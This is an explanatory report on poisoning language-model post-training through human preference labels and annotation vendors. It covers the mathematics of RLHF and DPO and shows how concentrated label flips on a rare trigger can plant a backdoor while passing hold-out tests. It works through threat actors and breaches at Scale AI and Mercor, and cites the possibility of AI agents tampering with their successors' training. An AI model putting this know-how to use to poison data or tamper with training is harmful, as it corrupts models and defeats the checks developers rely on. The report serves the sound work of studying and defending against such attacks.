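# Data poisoning and backdoors through human feedback and expert annotation

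## How human judgements become training data, and what it means to poison them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything it does, or it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular word, phrase or situation. Without this trigger, the model acts as its developer intended.

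Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. All later training is called post-training, and it relies heavily on people, who write example answers, choose between answers, set problems with known solutions and write rubrics, the criteria for grading. AI developers buy much of this work from outside companies called annotation vendors, so a model's behaviour depends partly on data from people the developer may never have met. Could one of those people corrupt a small part of the data and plant a behaviour that survives the rest of training and the tests that follow? Much depends on how far a single judgement can change a model, and the mathematics for working that out is fairly simple.

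### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and detailed account of the process. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

The contractors' first job was to write. Given a prompt, which is whatever a user might type, they composed the answer that a good assistant should give. About 13,000 prompts went into this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the model to imitate the answers. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

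loss = −log π(answer | prompt)

where π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the written answer. A likely answer has a loss near zero and an unlikely one has a large loss, so each training step makes the human's wording a little more probable. Nothing stands between writer and model here. The text that the person types is the text that the model learns to produce.

Their second job was to compare several answers the model had given to the same prompt and judge which were better. In the simplest case, a contractor chooses between two answers, A and B, and the record of that choice is a preference label. To save time, OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine answers at once, then split each ranking into pairs. Four answers yield six comparisons, and nine yield 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

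People cannot judge every answer that a model gives during training, so the labels train a second model, the reward model, to judge in their place. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model: they removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and had the network output a single number, r, for each prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, gives the number its meaning:

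P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person prefers answer A depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two.

Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the labels. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. In words: take the probability that the reward model gave to the choice which the person in fact made, and make it larger. The formula contains no term for whether the person chose well.

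A reward model roughly copies the preferences of its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two people working in good faith differed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

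### From a score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The classic form uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the same model as it stood at the start of this stage, usually just after SFT. PPO maximises the average, over many prompts and over the model's own answers to them, of

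r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty that grows when the model gives an answer much more often than the starting model would have, and β sets its strength. The average of that logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, training could move the model toward answers whose scores are unreliable, or narrow it to a single high-scoring answer.

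The penalty also limits what a corrupted score can do. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible solution to this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β). Suppose β is 0.5 and poison raises a bad answer's score one point above a good answer's, when the two scores had been equal. The odds of the bad answer against the good one then rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. That makes the bad answer the usual one if the odds were even to begin with, but leaves it very rare if they were one to a million. Real training only approaches this ideal solution, but a poisoned score still works by multiplying a tendency that the starting model already has.

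The PPO stage uses no human labels. OpenAI took all 31,000 prompts for this stage from customers, so a contractor who had put an odd phrase into a reward model prompt could not, as a contractor, put the same phrase into a PPO prompt.

### Other routes from people to the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same preference labels and does without the separate reward model. It runs the last formula backwards. If the best model for a given reward has that form, then one can read the reward off the model: it equals β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives

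loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Training on this loss makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the starting model. Preference labels act on the model directly, without a separate reward model in which their effect could weaken.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with a program that checks the model's output, for example whether it gives the right answer to a mathematics problem or obeys a precise instruction. The model earns a reward only if the check succeeds. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses RLVR as the final stage, after SFT and DPO. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, still follows the same three stages. People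 contribute the tasks, the correct solutions and the checking rule, so an attacker would have to corrupt one of those.

Rubrics have the most influence per word. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model produces the preference labels by applying a rubric, and humans write only the rubric. One sentence in it can affect every label, whereas a person who compares answers pair by pair affects one pair at a time. A rubric is also short enough for a colleague to read in full, unlike a modern training set. The SFT collection behind *OLMo-Detect* holds 939,344 prompts, against InstructGPT's 13,000, although Lambert and colleagues note that recipes now mix human data with model-generated text.

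### What one flipped label does

A label flip records the worse of two answers as the better one. If a reward model already scores the better answer one point higher, it gives that answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is then −log 0.73, or 0.31, for an honest label and −log 0.27, or 1.31, for a flipped one.

How much the model changes depends on the slope of the loss rather than its value, meaning how fast the loss falls as the score gap changes. The slope is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 for the honest label, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the flipped label, which narrows it. The flipped label's effect on the gap is therefore about 2.7 times as strong.

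| Lead of the better answer | Its chance of winning | Loss, honest label | Loss, flipped label | Pull of flipped label relative to honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 1 point | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 2.7 |
| 2 points | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 7.4 |
| 3 points | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 20.1 |

The more confident a reward model is in its prediction, the larger the update from a contrary label. DPO has the same property. Rafailov and colleagues point out that its updates give more weight to an example the more the model's implicit reward disagrees with the label. This is useful when the data is sound, because the model learns most from its mistakes, but a deliberately false label that contradicts the model gets the same extra weight.

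Honest labels counteract the false ones, however. Suppose an attacker has flipped a share f of many comparisons that are otherwise alike. The two effects balance when the gap between the answers' scores reaches log((1 − f) / f). With 5% of the labels flipped, the better answer still leads by 2.9 points; with 10% it leads by 2.2, and with 27% by one. The ranking reverses only when more than half of the labels are false, so random flips weaken a reward model's preference for better answers long before they reverse it.

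An attacker can do better by concentrating the flipped comparisons. If they all share some feature that appears in no honest comparison, such as a rare phrase in the prompt, then every label within that slice is false and no honest label contradicts them. The slice can be a tiny part of the dataset. This picture is idealised because it lets each kind of comparison have its own gap, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. The network has to learn that the rare phrase marks an exception, and only experiments can show whether it does and how many examples it needs.

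### Kinds of poison, and how to count it

Scattered and concentrated flips correspond to an older distinction in computer security. In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) separate attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity. An availability attack disrupts normal service for legitimate users. Indiscriminate poisoning does this by raising the model's error rate on inputs in general. An integrity attack leaves normal operation intact and evades detection. It may cause errors on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance or, with a backdoor, on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

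NIST (2025), the American standards institute, observes in its taxonomy of attacks that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine performance measures because it degrades them so much. It adds that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to have that effect. A backdoor can leave those measures unchanged. The concern about human feedback is therefore mostly about backdoors, since availability poisoning tends to require more poisoned data and is easier for a developer to notice.

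An attack on a classifier succeeds when the model outputs the wrong category, while an attack on a chatbot succeeds when the model behaves in an unwanted way, such as complying with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is absent. Without that second rate, a general failure of safety training could look like a backdoor. A model that complies with 90% of harmful requests when they carry the trigger and 88% when they do not has no meaningful backdoor, because the trigger barely changes its behaviour.

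The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that the attacker has corrupted, so readers need to know which dataset it refers to. Sanderson and colleagues trained their SFT models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They report SFT poisoning rates as shares of the refusal examples only, so a rate of 2% is 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole SFT set. A 2% rate in one experiment and a 0.37% rate in another may therefore refer to the same attack.

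Poisoning also requires intent, and most bad labels are unintentional. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat malicious and careless annotators as separate problems. Careless errors come from boredom, fading attention and lack of time. Employers often pay per example, which rewards haste, and some workers hand the job to a chatbot. These errors aren't always random. Casper and colleagues note that annotators who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints can drift towards evasive answers, so many people make the same mistake.

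A tired annotator and a saboteur can enter the same wrong label. OpenAI's honest labellers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, so a single wrong label is not evidence of sabotage. A saboteur's wrong labels form a pattern, because they cluster on examples that contain the trigger and consistently favour the result the attacker wants. Careless errors don't depend on the trigger, so they usually make the model less accurate overall.

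### Earlier attacks, and a warning

Data poisoning is older than chatbots. The first known attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) was an influential demonstration of poisoning a learning algorithm. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two categories. The one in the paper learned from 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The attack first flipped a label by copying an image of one digit and labelling it as the other. It then altered the image step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the 7 and 1 example, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs shown in the paper, a single altered image raised the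 error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the flipped label did alone.

This result is limited evidence about language models, for two reasons. First, the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues themselves call this assumption generally unrealistic and defend it as a worst case. Second, the attack reduced accuracy in general, which an ordinary test would reveal.

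Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, removed the second limitation and introduced much of the field's vocabulary. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on the customer's private test data. A dishonest firm can pass that test and still deliver a network that misbehaves on inputs the firm has chosen. In their best-known example, a road-sign detector classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carries a small sticker. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. The backdoor persisted when they retrained the American detector to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

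The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the entire training process. An annotator has far less power, contributing some examples among many to a process that someone else controls. But even outsiders with no access to the training process can do damage when a system learns from whatever they type. In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to make offensive statements. NIST lists Tay as the first real-world case of poisoning. The attack was crude and entirely visible, and it used no trigger.

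Casper and colleagues described how a hired annotator could plant a hidden trigger. They pointed to a project in which annotators could hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant on any subject, which let them write the prompts as well as judge the answers. A hostile annotator could include a certain phrase in some prompts and prefer the harmful answer each time, and the model might learn to associate the phrase with harmful answers. They classed the problem as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address it, and wrote that the feasibility of such attacks was unclear. Later the same year, Rando and Tramèr (2023) carried out such an attack through the full RLHF process in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

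## Who supplies the annotations, and where an attacker could get in

Rando and Tramèr's experiment started with a hostile annotator already in place. How likely that is outside a laboratory depends on who supplies the data and how much of it each person can handle. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. By November 2026 one vendor, Mercor, had a network of more than five million experts, Riley reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Far fewer do paid work in a given year. Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a Russian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

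### The vendors and their customers

The leading AI developers each spend roughly $1 billion a year on annotated data, according to the white paper *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). Estimates for the whole market are less reliable. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. At a steady growth rate, the market would be worth less than $2 billion in 2026. But Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in November 2026 that his company alone had gross sales of $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

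Scale AI was long the most prominent vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion, valuing the company at around $29 billion. OpenAI, Google and xAI had been major partners of Scale, and Hovde reports that some customers began to doubt its neutrality and look elsewhere. Forbes estimates that Surge AI is worth about $24 billion. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) describes Surge as a specialist in RLHF data and expert preferences, and Handshake AI as a rival that recruits through its academic network. Turing and many smaller firms also compete for this work.

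Mercor began in 2023 by matching programmers in India with American employers, then turned to supplying doctors, lawyers and other professionals to AI developers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document reported by The Information and summarised by 茄子. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so they received about $400 million.

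Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A dishonest employee at one vendor could therefore, in principle, reach several competing models.

Developers often reach annotators through more than one company. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Arends adds that, by SOMO's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some intermediaries employ their annotators, as the outsourcing firm Sama does in Nairobi. Others, such as Scale AI's platform Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task. Contracts may pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. A business that rents servers from Amazon can also hire annotators through vendors that Amazon recommends. Each additional company adds staff whom the developer did not choose.

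Not every company in a long chain holds the data. A former Sama worker told Arends that she and her colleagues did their work for Meta in Meta's software, and that Sama supplied only the time tracking. Someone who broke into Sama's systems would presumably find little training data there, although the annotators entered their work directly into Meta's systems. An intruder would find much more at a vendor that collects work on its own platform and delivers finished files.

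### From labels to expert work and practice environments

Developers once bought large volumes of simple labels, but they now want data closer to professional work, such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code. 茄子 writes that Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. Almost anyone can spot a wrong label on a photograph of a dog, but checking a legal opinion takes another lawyer, and people without legal training may miss a subtle error in it.

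Expert annotation is also harder to infiltrate. An impostor has to look like a qualified professional, and Mercor records interviews with its applicants and collects identity documents. An attacker would find it harder to create hundreds of accounts there than on a site where anyone can label photographs. The more likely danger is a small number of well-placed people whose work few colleagues can check.

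Vendors sell reinforcement learning environments as well as judgements. These environments extend the automatic rewards of RLVR to tasks in simulated software, where AI agents can practise. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers think these environments could replace part of human feedback. As with RLVR, though, people still have to write the tasks and the rules for success, and they may now work for a vendor.

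The vendor that supplies the annotations may also write the test. Riley explains that Mercor builds a benchmark for each business customer from that company's own standards and begins post-training from there. This makes commercial sense because it directs the training toward what the customer needs, but a dishonest person with access to both the training and the benchmark could plant a behaviour and make sure the benchmark didn't test for it. A customer with its own tests would be less exposed.

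### What each attacker could reach

To poison a dataset, an attacker has to change what goes into it or get someone else to accept a change. Being able to read the dataset only helps with planning. Vendors do not publish their access rules, so the entries below are inferences from how the work is organised and will not fit every company.

| Attacker | Could read | Could write | Could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
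| Single annotator | Own tasks and instructions | Own labels and answers, and on some projects the prompts | Nothing |
| Coordinated group | The tasks of all its members | The same kinds of data, across many more examples | One another's work, if checks rely on agreement |
| Person with a false or rented identity | Whatever the account can open | Whatever the account can submit | Whatever the account can approve |
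| Reviewer | Other people's work on the project | Corrections to that work | Which examples the vendor delivers |
| Vendor employee | Instructions, worker records and often whole datasets | Instructions, rubrics and finished files | Hiring, promotion and delivery |
| Intruder in the vendor's systems | Whatever the stolen credentials open | The same, if the credentials permit changes | Nothing officially, but might forge an approval |
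| Owner, or a state behind the owner | Anything it can make staff hand over | Anything it can make staff change | Senior hiring, security policy and subcontractors |

**A single annotator** has the least access, but it may be enough for an attack. If OpenAI's 40 contractors had shared the 33,000 reward-model prompts equally, each would have handled about 825. The average share in a workforce of 30,000 is tiny, but vendors divide their workers into projects, and one of 20 specialists on a medical project would supply about 5% of that project's data.

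Annotators often don't know whose model they are training. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* relays New York Magazine's reporting that Mercor withheld this information from its experts. That would be an obstacle for an attacker targeting a particular developer, but not for one willing to poison any model.

**A coordinated group** can defeat checks that stop one person. Suppose a vendor gives each comparison to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps the majority's choice. If a share p of the workforce is colluding, its members will form a majority on 3p² − 2p³ of the comparisons, which is 0.03% when p is 1% and 2.8% when p is 10%. Members who can choose their tasks, or join the same small project, would form a majority far more often. Even a lone attacker would sometimes have the deciding vote, because honest labellers often disagree.

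**A false or rented identity** undermines the assumption that each account belongs to one known person. Someone who rents a verified expert's account gets the expert's reputation and skips the background check. With several such accounts, one person could act as a group and continue the attack after one account is banned.

**A reviewer** can approve false labels and reject true ones. Rejecting true labels could remove the honest examples that contradict a backdoor, and a backdoor is easiest to plant when there are none.

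**A vendor employee** may be able to change data after the last review. An employee could also alter the instructions or the rubric so that honest annotators produce poisoned labels. Those labels would agree with one another, so a check that looks only for disagreement would miss them.

**An intruder** can at first do only what the stolen passwords and keys allow. Some credentials allow only reading, while others allow changing or deleting records. The theft of a vendor's data does not by itself show which kind the thief had.

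**An owner or a state** can use several of these routes at once. Hovde fears that foreign investment in American vendors could lead to the loss of valuable data and trade secrets. She sees sabotage of American AI as the worst case if developers come to depend on vendors that a foreign competitor controls. Vendors work closely with developers and may help build the systems that feed data to a model during training. They may also do this work far from their headquarters. Sapien has a base in San Francisco but employs labellers around the world, particularly in China, where the government offers annotation firms cheap loans and office space.

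Hovde considers foreign participation healthy as long as a company gains more from its reputation than from supplying bad data for a government, and as long as American developers do not depend on it for some critical kind of data. Vendors have a strong commercial incentive to supply clean data, because one caught poisoning a customer's model would probably lose its other customers too. That incentive gives customers less protection against a state that values the attack more than it values the company, and almost none against an employee who acts without the owner's knowledge.

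### Spam and open documents at Scale AI

Scale AI's difficulties show how ordinary weaknesses could help an attacker. Its Bulba Experts programme was supposed to have experts in relevant fields help train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and summarised by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text.

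People without the right expertise had evidently got through the screening. Scale's staff noticed the problem, but gibberish is easy to recognise once somebody reads it. A saboteur would do competent work on most tasks and corrupt only a few, so catching the spam is weak evidence that Scale would have caught sabotage.

Scale also failed to secure its documents. In 2025 Business Insider found that the company managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open these files, and outsiders could edit some of them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents running to thousands of pages, with internal instructions, training data and at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects.

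Nobody has reported that an outsider used this access to change instructions or training data. For poisoning, the ability to edit still matters more than the leak. A stranger might have altered annotators' instructions without a job at Scale or a stolen password, depending on which files were open. Google Docs normally keeps an edit history, so Scale could have looked for changes once it knew which files to check.

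### The Mercor breach

The Mercor breach of March 2026 began with LiteLLM, free software that many companies trusted to connect their applications to AI services. Programmers download it millions of times a day. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. The group obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public repository programmers install it from.

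LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the malicious versions to 24 March and estimates they were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, but the project's own notice is the better authority. The malicious code searched infected machines for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. Companies that had not chosen LiteLLM themselves were also at risk, because other software could install it automatically. Customers who ran the project's official packaged version were not affected, because it was set to use earlier, clean releases.

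At the end of March, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first victim of the campaign to identify itself publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer security incidents. Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the problem and that outside specialists were investigating.

Lapsus$, an older gang known for extortion, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the files, and that Mercor did not answer her specific questions about the claim. Samples on the gang's website appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

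According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the breach exposed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The Next Web reported that the breach may also have revealed how AI developers select data, what instructions they give annotators and how they train their models, but this remained unconfirmed.

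Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment at the time. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first class action on 1 April, accusing Mercor of failing to protect personal data. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

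In addition to claims about the breach, plaintiffs alleged that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and strongly disputed them. If the second allegation were true, some clients would have been training on data whose origin they did not know, which would make any poisoned data harder to trace.

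All these accounts describe stolen data, not altered labels. Any link from the theft to a poisoned model is an inference, but the theft could enable poisoning in at least three ways. First, the malware collected database passwords and cloud credentials. Some credentials of that kind let the holder change data, but it is not public whether those taken from Mercor did. Second, someone who knows how a developer gathers its data could design poison that looks normal. Halborn (2026), a security firm, raised this possibility for OpenAI. Third, interview recordings and identity documents could help an impostor pass as an expert Mercor had already approved.

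None of this is evidence that anyone corrupted a dataset. The lack of reports about altered labels doesn't prove that the datasets were intact either, because a saboteur, unlike a thief who wants a ransom, has good reason to keep quiet. Comparing Mercor's files with copies made before the breach would be a better test, but neither Mercor nor its customers have published such a comparison.

Mercor's business recovered quickly. By July it was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, as Dina reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), although Meta had still not resumed work. On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at that valuation, double its valuation a year earlier, from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce. Foody said the company had more than 100 customers.

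Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. American vendors already run labelling operations in China for Chinese customers, so the plan isn't unusual. Mercor would then supply both American and Chinese developers, and both would have reason to care how well it separates their projects and staff.

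### How hard is it to get in?

The hackers who claimed to have Mercor's data seem to have wanted money. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely attackers because theft and ransom pay better than corrupting a model. They consider states the most likely to try, since states have the resources and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, though the threat of prosecution partly deters insiders and terrorist groups have less chance of success. Their list also includes AI agents that pursue their own goals and might tamper with the training of their successors. They doubt that current models could do this but think later ones might.

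The Mercor breach fits their view of what criminals want. It also suggests that the categories can overlap. Lapsus$ put the stolen data up for auction, and a state could buy credentials or documents from criminals without breaking into a vendor itself. There is no report that any state did so here.

Banerjee and Aarne divide the attacks by purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient, much like the availability attacks in older research. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and they describe three forms of it. A systematic ideological bias is fairly easy to find because evaluators can ask about sensitive subjects repeatedly. A basic backdoor is harder to find, and they consider it already feasible. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model would plan and act to further the attacker's interests in many situations without needing a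 trigger. They think current models lack this ability. A basic backdoor is therefore the most plausible aim for a hostile annotator today.

It is debatable how exposed post-training data is to attack. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an outsider must first gain access to those sources. Banerjee and Aarne accept this but mention one exception, which is that an outsider could submit misleading ratings where developers train on users' ratings of answers. They argue that an attack from inside may succeed more often, because an insider can study the filters and write poison to pass them. They add that developers "likely" vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because developers expect hostile material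 on the web and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders.

That last claim is a judgement about developers' habits, and Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements to support it. The small size of expert datasets is a reason to doubt it, because a company can have people read a few thousand expert answers but not trillions of words from the web. But reading helps only if the reader can recognise poisoned answers, and the spam at Scale AI shows that even obvious rubbish can get into an expert programme.

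Much of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. Banerjee and Aarne mostly have a developer's own employees in mind, from junior engineers to chief executives. An annotator, by contrast, can write training data but knows little about the filters it must pass. Keeping data private is a weaker defence when a vendor hires tens of thousands of people a year, because an attacker can apply for a job instead of having to break in. The attacker might learn about the filters from other sources, such as an exposed manual or a breach at the vendor.

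The reporting on Scale AI and Mercor includes no confirmed case of a backdoor planted through an annotation vendor. The real-world backdoor that Banerjee and Aarne describe came through public data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it a way around its safety training. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The lack of a vendor case is only a modest reason to doubt the threat, since a successful backdoor would stay hidden and vendors rarely disclose what they find in their data. For now, the evidence that a hostile annotator could succeed comes from experiments.

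## The case that a small share of bad annotations is enough

A backdoor can need very few false labels if its trigger is rare. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, trained models on 42,537 comparisons. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to the prompts in 0.5% of these, about 212, and flips their labels. If no honest annotator happened to use the trigger, every label on a prompt that contains it is then false, even though the other 99.5% of the dataset is unchanged.

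The other 42,325 labels may not help even if they are all correct, because none of them shows what the model should do when the trigger appears. The gap between the scores on triggered prompts therefore keeps moving in the attacker's favour as long as training continues.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the poisoning. A developer can check a reward model by setting aside some comparisons and counting how often the model's scores agree with the labels. A random 1,000 comparisons would include about five that contain the trigger. Their labels are false too, so a thoroughly poisoned model would agree with all five, and the test would count its scores as correct.

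People who take this view claim that honest labels, even when they are the majority, offer no protection on prompts they don't cover. They don't claim that 212 false labels could make a model worse in general. Their argument assumes that a network will treat prompts containing the trigger as a separate case. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2023, nearly always on small open models.

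### Flipping labels to get longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who, like any annotator, could change which answer won a comparison but not the wording of the prompt or the answers. The attacker aimed to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token (a word or part of a word).

Researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from early 2023, using supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. The preference labels came from a public safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500, all on prompts containing a common question word that served as the trigger.

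The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean model on 70% of test prompts with the trigger and 54% without it. The average triggered answer grew from 65 tokens to 81. The effect depended heavily on how the flips were chosen. When they were chosen at random from the suitable comparisons, the poisoned model's answer was longer on only 46% of triggered prompts.

The reward model learned the exception much more cleanly than the final model did. It scored the longer answer higher in 65% of triggered comparisons, up from 33%, while the share in other comparisons stayed at 44%. The separation weakened during PPO, perhaps because a habit of writing at length spreads easily from one kind of prompt to another.

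This test was hard for the attacker in one respect, because honest labels on prompts with the trigger word contradicted the flipped ones. The word appeared in somewhat less than a quarter of the data, so the flips covered more than a fifth of the comparisons containing it. With a rarer trigger, fewer honest labels would have contradicted the flips, but an annotator who can only choose between answers has to use words the prompts already contain.

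Other results are less favourable to the attack. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a routine safety test might detect. In a version with no trigger, flipping a selected 5% of labels produced longer answers on 73% of prompts, but flipping 1% had no such effect. The attack needed about 3% of labels, or nearly 10,000, and Wang and colleagues describe RLHF as robust at low poisoning rates. They also assumed that the attacker could see the whole dataset.

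### Why DPO can need less poison than PPO

Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO needed about 4% of the labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues obtained similar harm from DPO with 0.5%, using three models of about seven billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. They added a trigger to some prompts, flipped the labels, and had GPT-4 grade the answers to harmful requests from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. These are the average grades for Llama 2 after five passes through the data:

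| Share of labels flipped | Flips chosen at random | Flips chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Flipping about 212 well-chosen labels did as much damage as flipping 1,700 at random. With random flips, DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO, and both were compromised when around 4% to 5% of labels were flipped. The two methods therefore differ in how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip.

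Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages make it less effective to choose carefully which labels to poison. DPO trains the model directly on the labels, so an attacker with a copy of the model can work out which labels matter most. PPO first uses the labels to train a reward model, which then scores answers the attacker has never seen. No experiment isolates this explanation, and it can't be complete, because Wang and colleagues' carefully chosen label flips were clearly more effective than random ones under PPO.

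The 0.5% figure also holds only under some conditions. After two passes through the data, Llama 2's grade was 2.09 with selected flips and 1.99 with random ones, so the attack had barely worked. On Mistral and Gemma, where a separate reward model trained on clean data was used to measure harm, selected flips in 0.5% of the data did about half as much harm as random flips in 4% after five passes. It took selected flips in 1% of the data to match the random ones on Gemma or exceed them on Mistral. The attack was also stronger when β, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point, was small.

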